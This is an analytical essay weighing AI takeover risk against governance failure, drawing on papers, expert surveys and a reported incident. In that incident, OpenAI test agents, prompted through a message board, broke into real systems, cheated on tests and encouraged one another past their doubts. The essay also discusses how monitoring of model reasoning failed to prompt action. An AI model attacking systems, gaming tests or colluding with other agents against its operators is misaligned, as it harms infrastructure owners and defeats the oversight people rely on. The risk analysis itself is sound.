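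| Kept working on tasks that seemed impossible | Gave rewards in training for some answers that agents had obtained by similar cheating |

### Which change would have prevented it

Better-aligned agents would have prevented the break-in even without safeguards. This standard was achievable, since some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. Others had doubts but dropped them. One recognised that it should not damage real systems, but carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

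The protections in OpenAI's products might also have been enough. When the company later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Even that might not have been enough with so many agents. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, puts the number of agents that used the messaging system at around 1,200. If 5% of them would have attacked other systems without the protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave a 45% chance that at least one would have done so.

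OpenAI also found that monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. The finding may overstate how well monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI assessed the system it uses now, after learning from the incident what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on duty on 27 June had let the test continue. OpenAI now expects people who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

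*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the argument that people will have many checkpoints at which they can intervene before AI causes a disaster. OpenAI had at least three such checkpoints before the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and in early July. It took serious action only at the last, and even then treated the problem as an ordinary security fault.

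Whether competition played a part is less clear. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do, and a company without rivals would want to know that too. Fortunato suggests an indirect connection, in which agents pursue the rewards that companies set, and companies respond to investors and governments that reward capability and speed. This is a plausible account of the industry, but nothing links it to the staff's decision on 27 June. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that weak oversight can let AI do harm than that competition weakens oversight.

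Some people also deny that the agents went rogue. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that a truly general intelligence would question a plan that had become absurd, whereas language models can only continue a story that is already under way. The argument does not easily explain why some agents refused to take part, though Archer and Suhendra could reply that refusing also continued the story. Even if they are right, a system that cannot question a bad plan may be as dangerous as one that has chosen it.

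The agents only partly fit the usual meaning of rogue AI. They bypassed their controls and pursued methods their operators had forbidden, but they were still trying to pass the test they had been given, and there is no sign that they resisted being switched off.

### Why the shares of blame need not add up to 100%

If either better-aligned agents or prompt action on the alerts would have prevented the break-in, then misalignment and weak oversight were both necessary for it, and each was responsible for all of it.

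Phenylketonuria is a well-known medical example. Children born with it cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is found in most protein, so an ordinary diet damages their brains. A special diet from birth largely prevents this damage, which also would not occur without the faulty genes, so the damage is due entirely to genes and also entirely to diet.

Suppose there were 100 AI disasters. Better alignment alone would have prevented 80 of them, better institutions alone would have prevented 70, and each disaster would have been prevented by at least one of the two. The shares add up to 150% because 50 disasters count towards both. Two researchers could therefore both be right if one said that misalignment causes 80% of AI disasters and the other said that institutional failure causes 70%.

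The shares can also add up to less than 100%. If two companies are each about to release the same dangerous system, making one of them careful prevents nothing, because the other will release it anyway. Each company's share is then zero, even though together they cause the whole disaster.

The ranking of the two pathways can therefore depend on how forecasters classify the shared cases. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe from governance failure alone, a 2% chance of one from a rogue AI that no institution could have stopped, and a 5% chance of one that needs both failures. Governance failure is more likely, at 9% to 2%, if the shared cases count toward it, but rogue AI is more likely, at 7% to 4%, if they count as rogue AI. A forecaster who gives one number for each pathway has to explain how they counted the shared cases.

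### How better alignment can make misuse easier

Progress against rogue AI can also increase the risk that people misuse AI to take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that an AI that reliably obeys its operators could help them seize power. A would-be dictator could do little with an AI that ignored instructions, because a plan with many steps works only if the AI keeps following it.

They conclude that people face a tradeoff between takeover and misuse, not a strict dilemma, because one risk can in principle be reduced without increasing the other. The risk of misuse depends heavily on whose goals the system shares. A company's owners could use a system that serves only them against everyone else, but a system that serves everyone whose interests matter morally would exclude no one they could target.

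Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plan. Or it might share its operators' current goals without adopting every goal they form later, which would make it harder to misuse for long. Conversely, a poorly aligned system that might seize power could still be obedient enough to help someone commit a single catastrophic attack.

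In practice, the tradeoff arises because many current methods can serve both good and bad goals. Training a model on human ratings pushes it towards whatever the raters prefer, whether those preferences are kind or cruel. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a related method in which a language model supplies the ratings, acknowledges that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems". If a model's weights are public, a small amount of further training can also cheaply remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

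Suppose that better alignment cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 8%. The total would fall from 13% to 10%, so the work would be worthwhile, but misuse would grow from less than a quarter of the danger to four fifths of it. Misuse differs from governance failure, but much of the remaining risk would depend on rules about who can use such a system and for what. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call good governance essential for this reason. They do not measure the size of the tradeoff, so it is unclear whether misuse would increase nearly as much as in this example.

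### Assumptions, history and timing

People often argue that governance failure is more likely because it requires fewer assumptions. For example, two armies could start a war by mistake even if their AI has no hidden aims. Carlsmith's argument for an AI takeover, by contrast, has six premises. In 2021 he gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance by 2070, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bareis and colleagues would add unstated assumptions about the chips, money and political support that a rogue AI would need.

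But the number of premises depends partly on how someone divides up the argument. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses only two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then considers four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or people might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that lead it to spare humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Carlsmith's version needs six things to go wrong, while this one needs all four ways of surviving to fail. If each had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be a 13% chance that none did.

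The governance pathway also requires more than an initial failure, such as a company cutting its safety tests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the harm then has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover before the result is existential.

A second argument is that institutions have failed many times, sometimes catastrophically, while no AI has ever taken over. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report impossibly large harvests. The state took grain based on these reports, and at least 15 million people died in the famine that followed. An official who told the truth looked worse than rivals who lied, much as a careful company can look slow. But the officials also lived under a dictatorship that punished bad news, so competition was only part of the cause.

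The lack of an AI takeover so far is weak evidence in either direction. If AI systems able to attempt one had existed for two years, with a 20% chance of succeeding each year, there would still be a 64% chance that no takeover had happened yet. AI under human control has not caused a million deaths either, so neither pathway has yet led to an AI catastrophe.

Timing is a clearer reason to think governance failure more likely, because AI that is already in use can cause it. Suppose governance failure adds one percentage point of risk every year, starting now, while rogue AI adds nothing for five years and two points a year after that. Governance failure then accounts for more of the cumulative risk until the tenth year, and rogue AI accounts for more from then on. With a shorter delay, rogue AI would overtake it sooner. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, notes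 that Amodei thought AI could potentially take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If Amodei is even roughly right, governance failure has little or no head start.

### Does unreliability make a takeover less likely?

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI is too unreliable for a takeover, and that this unreliability makes a gradual loss of control more likely.

A model with a high success rate can still be unreliable. If it completes a task 80% of the time, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. Skorburg reports that on real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but got five attempts in a row right only 29% of the time. He also cites a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability brought only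 small gains in reliability.

An AI attempting a takeover would have to be very reliable, because it might need to run a criminal business secretly or hide its aims for years. If it had a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake would expose it, it would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps. Skorburg adds that AI has progressed much more slowly in politics and organisations than in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

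Companies respond to this unreliability by keeping AI within narrow limits. Skorburg cites a survey of AI agent developers by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. To get more out of AI, companies will have to reorganise work around what it can do reliably, much as Waymo first ran its cars in sunny suburbs with new, regular roads. Because this reorganisation could be hard to reverse, Skorburg worries about it more than about an AI rebellion. He thinks extinction is very unlikely but a recoverable catastrophe is likely, for instance from unreliable agents connected to weapons or infrastructure.

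This is a good argument against plans that a single mistake would ruin, but it is much weaker when the AI can fail without consequences. The agents at OpenAI could try repeatedly and share whatever worked. If each of 1,200 agents had only a 1% chance of finding a way in, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

Those agents also made plenty of mistakes, such as crashing a shared service and setting off alerts, yet they kept going for weeks. An AI's mistakes protect people only if someone notices them and acts, so Skorburg's argument depends on the kind of oversight that failed at OpenAI. Skorburg also accepts that AI will not stay unreliable forever. If AI becomes reliable after companies have reorganised around it, a takeover would become easier when people are less able to do without AI.

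### What researchers thought in 2020

In surveys, researchers have rarely asked experts to compare the pathways directly. In August 2020, three researchers sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

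| Scenario | Closest pathway |
|---|---|
| A single hostile superintelligence quickly takes over | Rogue AI |
| Several AI systems that training has accidentally led to seek influence cause a catastrophe | Rogue AI |
| AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Between the two |
| AI makes a war between people much worse | Governance failure |
| Someone deliberately misuses AI | Neither |

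The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Despite these similar medians, respondents did not all consider the scenarios equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

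The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI. This total may overstate support for the rogue pathway, because the third scenario does not require an AI that resists anyone. The survey may also have raised the estimate for misalignment by giving it three of the five named options. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to judge the possible reasons a car might fail to start, and found that people rated a cause as more important when the list divided it into several parts.

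None of the five scenarios described companies cutting safeguards to keep up with rivals in peacetime. A respondent who feared that would have had to choose "other" or one of the scenarios it might lead to. The survey is also old, and 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their estimate for a hostile superintelligence since entering the field. The researchers published only a shortened version of the results and said they would do many things differently if they repeated the survey.

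### What 272 experts estimated for 2025 to 2030

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, spreading 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody added new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

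| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures | Experts who claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5% and 10% | 155 |

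The first three rows are higher, but the most relevant comparison is between competitive dynamics and misalignment, which are almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics is 12.0% to 21.6%, so the study cannot show which of the two is more likely.

The categories also overlap. The experts' definition of competitive dynamics was a race that increases the risk that developers "release unsafe and error-prone systems". If a company rushed out a misaligned model that then caused a catastrophe, the disaster would fit both that definition and the one for misalignment. It could also fit "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. The figures for competitive dynamics and governance failure can't be added to get a 31% chance for the governance pathway, because many of the same disasters would count twice. Saeri and colleagues did not ask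 for a combined estimate.

With pragmatic measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten points and the estimate for misalignment by eight. This might mean that experts think racing is easier to fix. But the questionnaire did not specify the measures, and the two groups of experts may have imagined different ones. A two-point difference is also too small to support much of a conclusion.

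The threshold for a catastrophe also makes the comparison harder. An outcome could qualify because it caused $100 billion in losses or permanent authoritarian rule, even if nobody died. This probably raises estimates for risks that mainly cause economic or political damage, relative to estimates for a takeover that would kill people.

The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026. One doubted that AI was advanced enough to create its own goals, though some systems in private testing might be. That expert might have reconsidered after seeing agents give up their assigned work to help a "swarm", or might have seen this as just a new way of cheating on a test.

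When all 272 experts in the study were asked to choose their three greatest concerns, neither competitive dynamics nor misalignment was among the five most common answers. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%.

### Why individual estimates disagree

Individual researchers sometimes give clearer rankings, but the rankings conflict. Critch put the chance of a gradual surrender of control at at least 10%, well above his figure for a takeover by a single power. Davidson thought that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was much less likely than a misalignment catastrophe or extreme concentration of power. Much of the difference arises because Critch's estimate could include slightly misaligned AI, while Davidson excluded every case in which alignment had failed.

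Other well-known estimates do not separate the pathways. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade could cover both a system that escaped from a careful developer and one that a hurried developer released. In response to such warnings, Franzen writes that he worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. Fortunato thinks a gradual loss of control is more plausible than a sudden one. He adds that the law is badly prepared for it, because liability rules require one actor whose action caused the harm, and there may be no such actor when thousands of agents interact.

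Swoboda and colleagues also examine the "Argument from Human Frailty", which shifts attention from AI's own behaviour to human failings. The argument is a good reason to take governance seriously, but it does little to show that rogue AI is unlikely, because careless, greedy or frightened people are also the most likely to release a system they cannot control.

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to rank the pathways or estimate the probability of extinction. They adapt a method engineers use to analyse how a machine might fail, but leave out the scores engineers often give each fault for how likely it is and how easily someone would detect it. They argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for an early step in both pathways, because agents attacked systems without permission and people failed to act on warnings. It is not evidence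 that a much larger attack would also go unstopped, or that people could not recover from one.
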